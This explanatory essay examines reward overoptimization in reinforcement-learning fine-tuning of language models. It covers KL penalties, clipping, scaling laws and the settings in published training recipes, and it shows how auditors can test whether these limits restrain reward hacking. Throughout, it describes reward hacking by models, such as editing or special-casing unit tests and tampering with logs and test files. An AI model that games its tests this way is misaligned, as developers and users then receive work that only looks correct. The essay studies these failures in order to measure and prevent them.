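# Hidden Limits on Optimization in Standard Language Model Fine-Tuning

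## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A developer takes a model that already writes fluent text, has it answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies first used the method to turn text-completion models into helpful chatbots, and now also use it to improve models at mathematics, programming and multi-step work with software tools.

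The score used in training is a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model can learn to produce text that scores well but is bad. How far this goes depends partly on how hard training pushes the score up. Ordinary pipelines contain several settings that limit this pressure: a penalty for drifting away from the original model, a clip on the size of each update, a bonus for randomness, and a short training run. Engineers adopted most of these to keep training stable or cheap, or to keep the prose readable, but people often credit them with preventing this problem too. We can test whether they do, given a few definitions and a way to measure the loss of quality.

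### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and researchers call this distribution the policy.

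Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook, describes the basic training cycle. The policy samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and a reward function gives each response a numerical score. The optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in better-than-expected responses more probable and those in worse ones less probable. The updated policy responds to the next batch, and the cycle repeats until the developer ends the run. No one needs to show the model a correct answer during this cycle. Training strengthens behavior the policy already produces occasionally, including bad habits as well as good ones.

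Many current algorithms descend from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward a half-finished response will earn, and it treats a response as good when its reward exceeds that prediction. It commonly takes one to four update steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the version that wrote the responses, so PPO uses clipping to avoid overshooting. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction the reward favours, the objective goes flat and no longer pushes it further within that batch. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

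PPO fine-tuning involves two older copies of the policy, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about how much the policy's drift is limited. The rollout policy is the recent version that generated the current batch. PPO's clipping compares the current policy against this copy, which the training code refreshes with each batch. The reference policy is a frozen copy, usually from before reinforcement learning began, and developers measure or penalize drift from it over the whole run. A policy can stay close to the rollout policy at every step and still end up far from the reference policy.

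### What the score leaves out

The true reward is what the designers want, but no pipeline can compute it, so training maximizes a proxy reward that approximates it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys the usual proxies and how each one goes wrong. For chatbots, the proxy is typically a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments which of two responses is better. It reduces varied, context-dependent preferences to one number, and it learns to reward whatever tended to accompany approval in the data, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. Some pipelines instead use a judge model, another language model that grades responses, and the policy inherits its biases. Even automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code or a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem, can reward bad reasoning. A checker that checks only the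 final answer gives full marks to a correct guess, even if the reasoning given for it is invented.

An exploit is a kind of response that earns high proxy reward without earning true reward. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives two everyday examples: long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that raise a reward model's output because of a quirk in its training. In programming tasks, an exploit may involve rewriting the tests. Proxy exploitation, or reward hacking, is training that raises the proxy reward through exploits.

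Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Exploitation can begin well before that, since a policy may learn real improvements and exploits together, and the true reward keeps rising as long as the improvements outweigh the exploits. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model can earn high proxy reward even on prompts it has never seen, so measuring proxy reward on new prompts will not reveal the flaw in what the proxy measures.

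### KL divergence

To say how far optimization has gone, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. They use Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) · log [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

The sum runs over all responses y, and natural logarithms give the KL in nats. Suppose a prompt asks the model to fix a failing program, and the reference policy has only two responses: 90 percent of the time it fixes the code, and 10 percent of the time it edits the test so that the test passes. If training makes the two equally likely, the KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. The KL values for other trained policies are as follows.

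| How often the policy edits the test | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 |
| 10% (unchanged) | 0 |
| 50% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 1.76 |
| 100% | 2.30 |

Dropping the exploit produces little KL divergence, while adopting it completely produces log(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats. If the reference policy had edited the test only once in a thousand responses, adopting the exploit completely would produce log(1,000), about 6.9 nats. The asymmetry arises because KL is averaged over the trained policy's own responses, so it is large when that policy favours text that the reference policy rarely wrote.

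OpenAI's post on the mathematics behind the method, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, treats KL as the amount of optimization done. It illustrates this with a procedure that draws responses from the reference policy and keeps the first one that falls in a chosen set. The KL of this procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so ten nats correspond to a filter that accepts about one response in 22,000.

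Published KL figures are directly comparable only if they are all per token or all per response. The KL of a response is the sum of the expected contributions from its tokens, so an average of only 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracking true reward with human ratings is expensive because a smooth curve needs a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy, in most runs a GPT-3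 model with 1.2 billion parameters, was optimized only against a proxy, and the gold model scored the results.

The proxy is trained on a finite sample of the gold model's preferences, just as a real reward model is trained on a finite sample of people's preferences. The difference is that the experimenters can query the gold model, which serves as the ground truth, as often as they like.

They optimized with PPO, using no KL penalty except in a set of runs that varied it, and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the paper's appendix, the proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score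 rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and a clean trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

Best-of-n has the attraction that its KL follows from n alone. Rank every response the reference policy can give by proxy reward, and let u be a response's percentile, between 0 and 1. A random response has u spread evenly. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because all n draws must fall at or below it. The KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since log u then averages −1/n, the result is

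KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats. Sampling 60 times as many responses adds only about four nats, so best-of-n can apply only mild optimization with a practical number of samples. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 60,000 responses per prompt.

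Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is an upper bound and can far exceed the true KL. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one that passes and one that fails. Best-of-n fails only when all n draws fail, so as n grows the policy approaches passing every time. Its KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound. The formula is accurate when every response is improbable enough that n² times the probability of the most likely one is far below 1. It also needs a reward that ranks responses finely. With a pass/fail checker and ties broken at random, the KL of best-of-n cannot exceed the logarithm of one over the pass rate, so if one response in twenty passes, the KL is at most 3.0 nats for any n.

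### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL, with the starting policy's average gold reward set at zero. The curves rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted them:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward climbs and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and the researchers acknowledge that the formula probably fails there. Alternatives with a finite slope fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.

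Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/2β, KL = α²/4β², peak gold reward = α²/4β

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score. It is the position of the maximum; the height is α²/4β.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, and it vanishes where log d = α/β − 1:

d = e^(α/β − 1), KL = e^(2α/β − 2), peak gold reward = β·e^(α/β − 1)

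Because the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, a modest change in that ratio can move it a long way. If α/β is 2, for example, reinforcement learning peaks at 7.4 nats and best-of-n at 1 nat. A somewhat better proxy might raise the ratio to 3, which would move the peaks to 55 and 2.25 nats. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, while reinforcement learning loses its gain at e² (about 7.4) times the KL of its peak. A KL budget that proved safe with one proxy is therefore a poor guide to what is safe with another.

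In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, and α hardly changed with proxy size for reinforcement learning. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to the proxy being wrong about outputs unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects partly for noise, but if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, this only slows the rise in gold reward. The expected gain in gold reward is then the gain in proxy reward times Var(gold)/(Var(gold)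 + Var(noise)), which is half if the two variances are equal. Gao and colleagues read α as reflecting the noise and β as reflecting the proxy's errors on unfamiliar outputs.

The gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human judgment, so the gold method counts an output that exploits errors in both models as a success. Gao and colleagues also warned in 2022 that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and that the curves might not hold for models that can. The coding agents of 2026 work with tools, logs and test files, and Wang and colleagues list tampering with those among the established forms of reward hacking, so the warning now applies to ordinary pipelines.

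A recent follow-up concerns the amount of preference data, which the original laws had left vague. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model where gold rewards follow a normal distribution with spread σ, they proved that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

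σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimization beyond about log(pM) nats has nothing left to work with, since the data contain no further information about which responses are good. The logarithm is unforgiving: doubling the ceiling means raising pM to roughly its fourth power. In the experiments the best gold reward reached did grow like the square root of log M, with fits above 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The tests covered best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy, so the reinforcement learning law still rests on the 2022 experiments.

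### Why KL cannot compare methods

KL is a rough measure of how hard a pipeline has optimized, so a run that ends at 20 nats has probably been pushed harder than one that ends at 5, but only if both use the same method and setup. Across methods the comparison fails because, as OpenAI puts it, "not all nats are equal". In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning reached a given gold reward at a much higher KL than best-of-n, and overoptimization also set in at a much higher KL. Best-of-n only shifts probability among responses the starting policy already gives, strictly by proxy score. In reinforcement learning each step builds on the one before, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two scores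 and peaked at a higher gold reward.

A policy can drift from its reference policy in ways that don't affect reward. If it switches from American to British spelling, its KL divergence from the reference policy rises, but the proxy and gold reward models may score its outputs the same as before. A rise in KL therefore doesn't always mean that the policy has exploited the proxy.

The opposite case, in which behaviour changes but nearly every token is as probable as before, should worry an auditor more. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers to a certain kind of task with a plan to solve it and the other half with a plan to special-case the tests. A policy that always chooses the second opening, then follows the reference policy exactly, has a KL divergence from it of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

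Measurements on trained models suggest that reinforcement learning often works by changing a few decisive tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the next-token distributions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83 percent of positions in one version and more than 98 percent in the other. The team then swapped tokens between models during generation. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the base model's text recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of base-model choices into the trained model's text removed it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, found that on mathematical text, the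 5 percent of tokens where the model had been least certain accounted for 49.9 percent of the total shift. These experiments studied legitimate gains in mathematics and did not look for exploits, but there is no obvious reason why an exploit could not also depend on a few tokens.

Even with a single method, similar KL values can accompany different amounts of overoptimization in models of different sizes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes with an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to the reference policy. KL rose steadily without immediate collapse at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but similar KL values accompanied severe overoptimization at 2.8 billion. There is also a theoretical limit on what a KL penalty can guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the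 probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

### Bounds, delays, incidental

A low KL reading is therefore weak evidence that anything restrained the policy. Better evidence comes from changing one limit while holding the others fixed, and measuring the exploit rate (the share of responses that use a known exploit) or the gold reward. This comparison can support one of three conclusions about the limit.

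A limit bounds proxy exploitation if it caps the rate of exploitation no matter how long training runs. Experiments alone cannot establish this, because every run ends. Establishing it also requires an argument, usually a calculation, that even the policy that maximizes the training objective uses the exploit no more than a stated share of the time. The experiments must be long runs in which the exploit rate levels off near that share, and that level must change when the developer changes the setting that controls the limit. The size of the share also matters, because a cap at 95 percent is a bound mathematically but has no practical use.

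A limit that only delays exploitation lets a run reach the same exploit rate, or the same fall in gold reward, as an unrestrained run, but after more steps. A short run can make a delay look like a bound, so telling them apart requires training well past the point where the unrestrained run went wrong. A delay gives a developer who watches the run more time to catch the problem, but it prevents exploitation only if something else ends the run before the exploitation develops.

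A limit is incidental when it has no dependable effect on exploitation. A single comparison that finds no difference is not enough to show this, because runs with identical settings vary with the random seed. The limit's effect must either be small relative to that variation across several seeds or change direction between models or tasks. An incidental limit may still be worth keeping for the reason engineers introduced it, such as stable training.

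All three verdicts depend on the strength of the limit and on the exploit. A KL penalty strong enough to suppress an exploit that the reference policy almost never produces may do very little to suppress an equally rewarding one that the policy produces in one of every ten responses.

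## Listing the limits in a published training recipe

Researchers need to know that a pipeline contains a limit before they can test it, but technical reports rarely list the limits in one place. The formula for the training objective shows whether there is a KL penalty or a clip. Their strengths are usually in a table of hyperparameters (the numbers developers choose before a run), often in an appendix. Other limits appear in passages about hardware, data or reward design, where the developers may not describe them as limits.

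### A worked example: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, shows why the scattered details matter. DeepSeek trained the first of these models, R1-Zero, only on rule-based rewards, which come from programs that check a response's answer and format. The objective includes a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the reference changed 25 times during training. In the last 400 steps, the penalty measured drift from a model that had already gone through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A reader who missed the replacements would conclude that the penalty tied the policy to its starting point throughout.

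The clip compares the model with the rollout policy, which was replaced even more often. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 parts and made one update on each part, so the rollout policy changed every 16 updates. Neither setting capped the total distance from the original model, which was limited mostly by the learning rate and the decision to stop training.

The example suggests four questions to ask about any setting. What does it measure change from? Does it act on each update or over the whole run? Why did developers adopt it? Do current recipes still use it? Here are the usual answers for the four best-known limits.

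| Limit | Measures change from | Acts over | Reason for adoption | Use in recent recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Reference policy | The whole run, if the reference stays fixed | Keeping the model near text that the reward can judge | Common with reward models, often absent with rule-based rewards |
| PPO clipping | Rollout policy | One batch | Stable training when a batch serves for several updates | Very common, with widely varying ranges |
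| Entropy bonus | Uniform randomness | Each update | Stability and continued exploration | Rare |
| Number of steps | The clock | The whole run | Compute budget, or a peak in measured quality | Universal |

The KL penalty is the only one of the four limits that developers adopted largely to prevent exploits. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model learns from the initial policy's responses, so it should stay accurate while the policy stays close to that initial version. This argument is weaker if the reference policy moves during the run, because a policy close to a recent checkpoint may still produce responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

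The label "KL" is therefore not enough to identify the anchor. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), which studies training with older batches of responses, replaces PPO's clip with a KL term. One set of its runs uses β = 0.03, 30 times DeepSeek's value, and refreshes the reference every 50 updates. The term therefore restrains change from a recent policy, roughly as a clip does. Notation can also mislead. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of training on preference data, a footnote puts the reference policy in the denominator of the clipped ratio, where standard PPO has the rollout policy. When a formula and a description seem to disagree, readers can only confirm which copy the run used by checking the training code.

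### Published settings

Two papers from 2022 describe early chatbot training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* covers InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers a similar assistant. Both companies used reward models trained on human preferences.

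The reasoning recipes of 2025 mostly use rule-based rewards. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to reproduce R1-Zero's results with plain PPO in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, modified GRPO for the same purpose. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a large Chinese model for reasoning, coding and tool use, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Two reports from 2026 give comparable detail. *Leum-VL Technical Report* describes a model that interprets visual material, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* studies training on maths problems with checkable answers.

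In the table, a dash means that the main description of the run gives no figure, though an appendix or the code may.

| Recipe | KL penalty (β) | Clip range (ε) | Entropy bonus | Length of run | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02, fixed reference | 0.2 | — | 256,000 responses, about 4,000 updates | — |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | 0.001 | 0.2 | None | — | 1% of the pretraining rate |
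| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001, new reference every 400 steps | — | None | 10,400 steps | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | 0.001, new reference every 400 steps | 10 | None | — | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | None | 0.2 | None | 1,200 steps | 10⁻⁶, falling to 3 × 10⁻⁷ in the last 100 steps |
| *DAPO* | None | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | None | — | 10⁻⁶ |
| *GLM-4.5* | None | — | — | — | — |
| *Olmo 3*, Think 32B | None | Wider upward than downward | — | 750 steps, later 2,300 | — |
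| *Leum-VL Technical Report* | None | — | — | 150 steps | 10⁻⁶, falling to 10⁻⁷ |
| *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* | None | — | — | 140 steps | 10⁻⁶ at its peak |

The figures in these columns are not always comparable between recipes, and step counts are the least comparable. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and Open-Reasoner-Zero for 1,200, but each step used 512 responses in R1-Zero and 8,192 in Open-Reasoner-Zero. R1-Zero therefore had the shorter run by number of responses, with 5.3 million against 9.8 million. In the diversity study, a step is a batch of 1,024 problems split into eight parts, with one update per part, so its 140 steps contain about 1,120 updates and cover the whole problem set about 20 times.

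How far a model's weights can move depends more on the number of updates and the learning rate than on the number of responses. With common Adam-type optimizers, each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a rough upper limit on the movement, and R1-Zero's limit is about 27 times Open-Reasoner-Zero's. This limit is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, because successive updates partly cancel and a small change in weights can have large effects. It is still a better measure of how much room a run had to change the model than the step count alone.

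A published clip range can also have no effect. Hu and colleagues list ε = 0.2 but make exactly one policy update per batch. At that update, the current policy and the rollout policy are the same model, so every probability ratio equals 1 and the clip never applies. Leum-VL's developers also made a single update per batch. DeepSeek's clip, with ε = 10, can take effect but is very loose. It lets a probability rise elevenfold before the objective goes flat. It sets no lower limit, because the ratio would have to fall below −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek says a smaller ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable.

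Values of ε are comparable only within one algorithm. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) follows each method's original paper, listing 0.2 for GRPO and, for GSPO, 0.0003 as the lower limit and 0.0004 as the upper. GSPO clips one ratio for the whole response, while GRPO clips one for each token, so the smaller values don't mean that GSPO is hundreds of times stricter.

Entropy bonuses, familiar from older reinforcement learning, are rare in these recipes. Anthropic reports using none, as do Hu and colleagues, and the objectives in the DeepSeek and DAPO reports contain none. The DAPO team widened the upper side of the clip range to keep the policy from becoming too predictable. GLM-4.5's developers instead raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, whenever the average reward levelled off.

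The GLM-4.5 row has few entries for a model of its size, and the formulas in the GLM-4.5 report don't supply the missing ones. For training on web search and coding tasks, the printed objective averages each response's reward minus the group's mean reward. That average is always zero, whatever the policy does, so the formula must leave out factors needed for training. It also doesn't show whether the developers kept the clip for these tasks.

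### Reasons for dropping the KL penalty

The DAPO team gave the shortest argument for dropping the penalty. Chatbot training aims to adjust behaviour without moving far from the initial model, but a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from it, so the team wrote that "this restriction is not necessary". This explains why a penalty might hinder learning, but it does not show that a model trained without one will change only in useful ways. For that, the team relied on the reward. They scored final answers with a rule because reward models are prone to exploitation, and they converted the answers in their dataset to integers to reduce scoring errors.

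Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, with the penalty deducted from the reward, and with it as a separate term in the loss. The version without the penalty had the best average score on two sets of maths problems and one of science questions, and its responses grew longest. The penalty also slowed training, used computing power and added a coefficient to tune. This is good evidence of the penalty's drawbacks, but benchmark accuracy cannot show whether the penalty prevented any exploits. Hu and colleagues argued that their simple reward, one point for a matching answer and zero otherwise, "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". That claim is too strong, because such a checker also rewards lucky guesses.

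Later developers often cite such results instead of repeating the test. The diversity study set the KL coefficient to zero because earlier work had found the penalty harmful where the reward is exact. GLM-4.5's developers left the KL term out of their version of GRPO without giving a reason. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples of a wider move away from the penalty for rule-based rewards, which they attribute to the penalty slowing training and bringing doubtful gains. The institute behind Olmo 3 still included a KL coefficient in its settings for checkable tasks in the previous generation of Olmo models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

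Sometimes a recipe omits a limit because of hardware. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and maths questions, used two H100 graphics processors, and the policy and a reference model did not fit in memory together. Removing the reference model also removed the KL penalty. An auditor who sees "no KL penalty" in a table could easily mistake the omission for a judgment that the reward was safe.

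Leum-VL's developers disabled the KL penalty and measured the resulting drift, which few others report. The KL from the reference policy stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps, which they interpreted as gradual change. The short run and low learning rate probably explain much of this, so the result is weak evidence about a run ten times as long. A KL of 0.3 is also not necessarily small. The report does not specify with the figure whether it is per token or per response. If it is per token, a 1,000-token response could have drifted by up to 300 nats. If it is per response, an exploit could still have grown from 10 percent of responses to about 39 percent.

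### Reasons for keeping it

Like the DAPO team, DeepSeek's researchers observed that thousands of steps of reasoning training move a policy far from its starting point, but they kept the KL penalty and moved the reference. They described this as a balance between room to explore and stable training. InstructGPT-style training subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so the total grows with response length, and DeepSeek warned that this can discourage long answers. DeepSeek used GRPO, which puts the KL term directly in the loss instead. R1's second stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It kept most of the first stage's settings but used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

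Developers have more readily connected β with exploitation when training with reward models. OpenAI found for InstructGPT that β values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and trained with 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* started from β = 0.05 and lowered it to 0.0325 for reward models with 70 billion parameters. The weaker penalty improved results with larger reward models but not with smaller ones, consistent with earlier findings that better reward models are harder to overoptimize. In these cases, the penalty compensates for a known weakness in the reward model, and developers relax it as the reward model improves.

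The value of β still means little out of context. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, used 0.02 with a reward based on human preferences and 0.002 with a simulated one, after tuning each. *AlpacaFarm* notes that a suitable β depends on when the run stops and on the scale of the rewards. The scale matters because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by ten. Anthropic's 0.001 and OpenAI's 0.02 therefore do not show that OpenAI restrained its model 20 times as strongly. To work out whether a given β can rule out an exploit, an auditor also needs to know how much extra reward the exploit earns.

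According to Lambert, most implementations of training on human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026, while other restraints tended to last only one generation of models. Some reasoning models also kept the penalty, and Hu and colleagues name R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 as examples. Ackermann and colleagues warn against extending the newer practice of omitting it to training with reward models or judge models, where they expect reward hacking. But they do not think a fixed reference is the best remedy. In their summarization tests, periodically resetting the reference led to policies whose responses the reward model scored more accurately.

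The case for dropping the KL penalty thus depends on the checker, and a pipeline may use several kinds. GLM-4.5's developers trained instruction following with a mixture of fixed rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques. They saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in roughly 1,000 steps, which they credited to the mixed feedback. In their section on reasoning tasks, they say they excluded the KL penalty, but this leaves unclear whether the instruction-following run had one. An auditor should record the penalty separately for each stage and each type of reward.

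### Limits that rarely count as limits

Five other features of training recipes restrict what a policy can learn, although developers seldom discuss them in that light.

- Gradient-norm clipping scales down any update whose gradient is longer than a set threshold (AlpacaFarm's developers used 1), which tames unusual batches but places no cap on the sum of many ordinary ones.
- Low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices that developers add to a frozen model to save memory, narrow the kinds of weight change available for the whole run, though no simple formula turns that into a limit on behaviour.
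- A mixed-in pretraining loss also trains the policy to predict ordinary text. OpenAI added one to InstructGPT, with a weight of 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every response, because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on standard language tests.
- Reward normalization puts rewards on a common scale, which tames very large scores but can amplify rare successes.
- Response length caps rule out any exploit that needs more tokens than the cap allows, and bound how far a policy can pad its answers.

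Reward normalization can work against limits on optimization. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one response in a group of 16 passes a pass/fail test, perhaps by an exploit. Subtracting the mean gives it a score of 0.94, and dividing by the standard deviation raises that to 3.9. In a group where half the responses pass, the division raises each passing score only from 0.5 to 1. The division thus roughly doubles the weight of the rare success relative to the common one. The Aryabhata 2 recipe omits this step, so it doesn't give rare successes the extra weight, whether they are exploits or insights.

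Length caps can restrict a run more than any setting in the table. InstructGPT had a limit of about 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's responses to 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200 and then doubled the limit. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point, which is strong evidence that the cap had been limiting the policy. The treatment of responses that reach the cap also matters. The DAPO recipe allows 20,480 tokens but applies a growing penalty beyond 16,384, which encourages shorter responses. Aryabhata 2's developers excluded cut-off responses from learning, so the policy was not penalized for exceeding the limit.

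Even a recipe with none of these settings somewhat favours policies close to the starting model. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that when many policies can solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on one with low KL from the original model. It learns from responses the policy already gives, so it finds nearby solutions first. This helps a model retain its earlier skills but is less reassuring about exploits, since the same tendency could favour a shortcut the model already takes occasionally over a real solution it almost never finds.

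### What closed laboratories leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their KL coefficients and clip ranges in 2022. In March 2025, the DAPO team complained that reports on reasoning models hid the algorithm and the main ingredients of the recipe. Their examples included OpenAI's o1, xAI's Grok 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Chinese models such as Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* now gives the settings in the table above, so the complaint no longer applies to it. Because reports can be updated in this way, it is worth looking for the latest version.

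Outsiders generally cannot find out whether a closed model was trained with a KL penalty, how often the reference policy changed, how many updates the developers made, which rewards applied at which stage, or how the developers decided when to stop. Olmo 3's developers were unusually frank about why they stopped. They released a model after 750 steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps, when they ran out of computing power while scores were still rising. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether a run ended because the compute budget ran out, quality had peaked, or someone had noticed the policy exploiting the reward.

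## The KL penalty: calculating which exploits it can rule out

A KL penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. If the reference stays fixed, a simple formula gives the policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty. An auditor can use it to calculate how often that policy would use a particular exploit before anyone trains a model. The auditor needs to know β, the extra reward the exploit earns, and how often the reference policy already produces it.

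### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a compact derivation of the maximum. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

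R(y) − β · (log [policy(y) / reference(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Here R(y) is the proxy reward of response y. Solving for the policy, and choosing λ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

optimal(y) = reference(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of reference(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses. The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero.

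*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the top-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect, and the model would lose its variety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts the Bayesian interpretation as a safety advantage, because much of what developers want from fine-tuning does not require unlimited pursuit of reward.

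How mild the update is depends on β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with β = 0.001, which it describes as a common setting. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy gives that response about 10⁴³ times as often as the other.

### Equal rewards keep their odds

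Dividing the optimal probability of one response by that of another cancels Z:

optimal(a) / optimal(b) = reference(a) / reference(b) · exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

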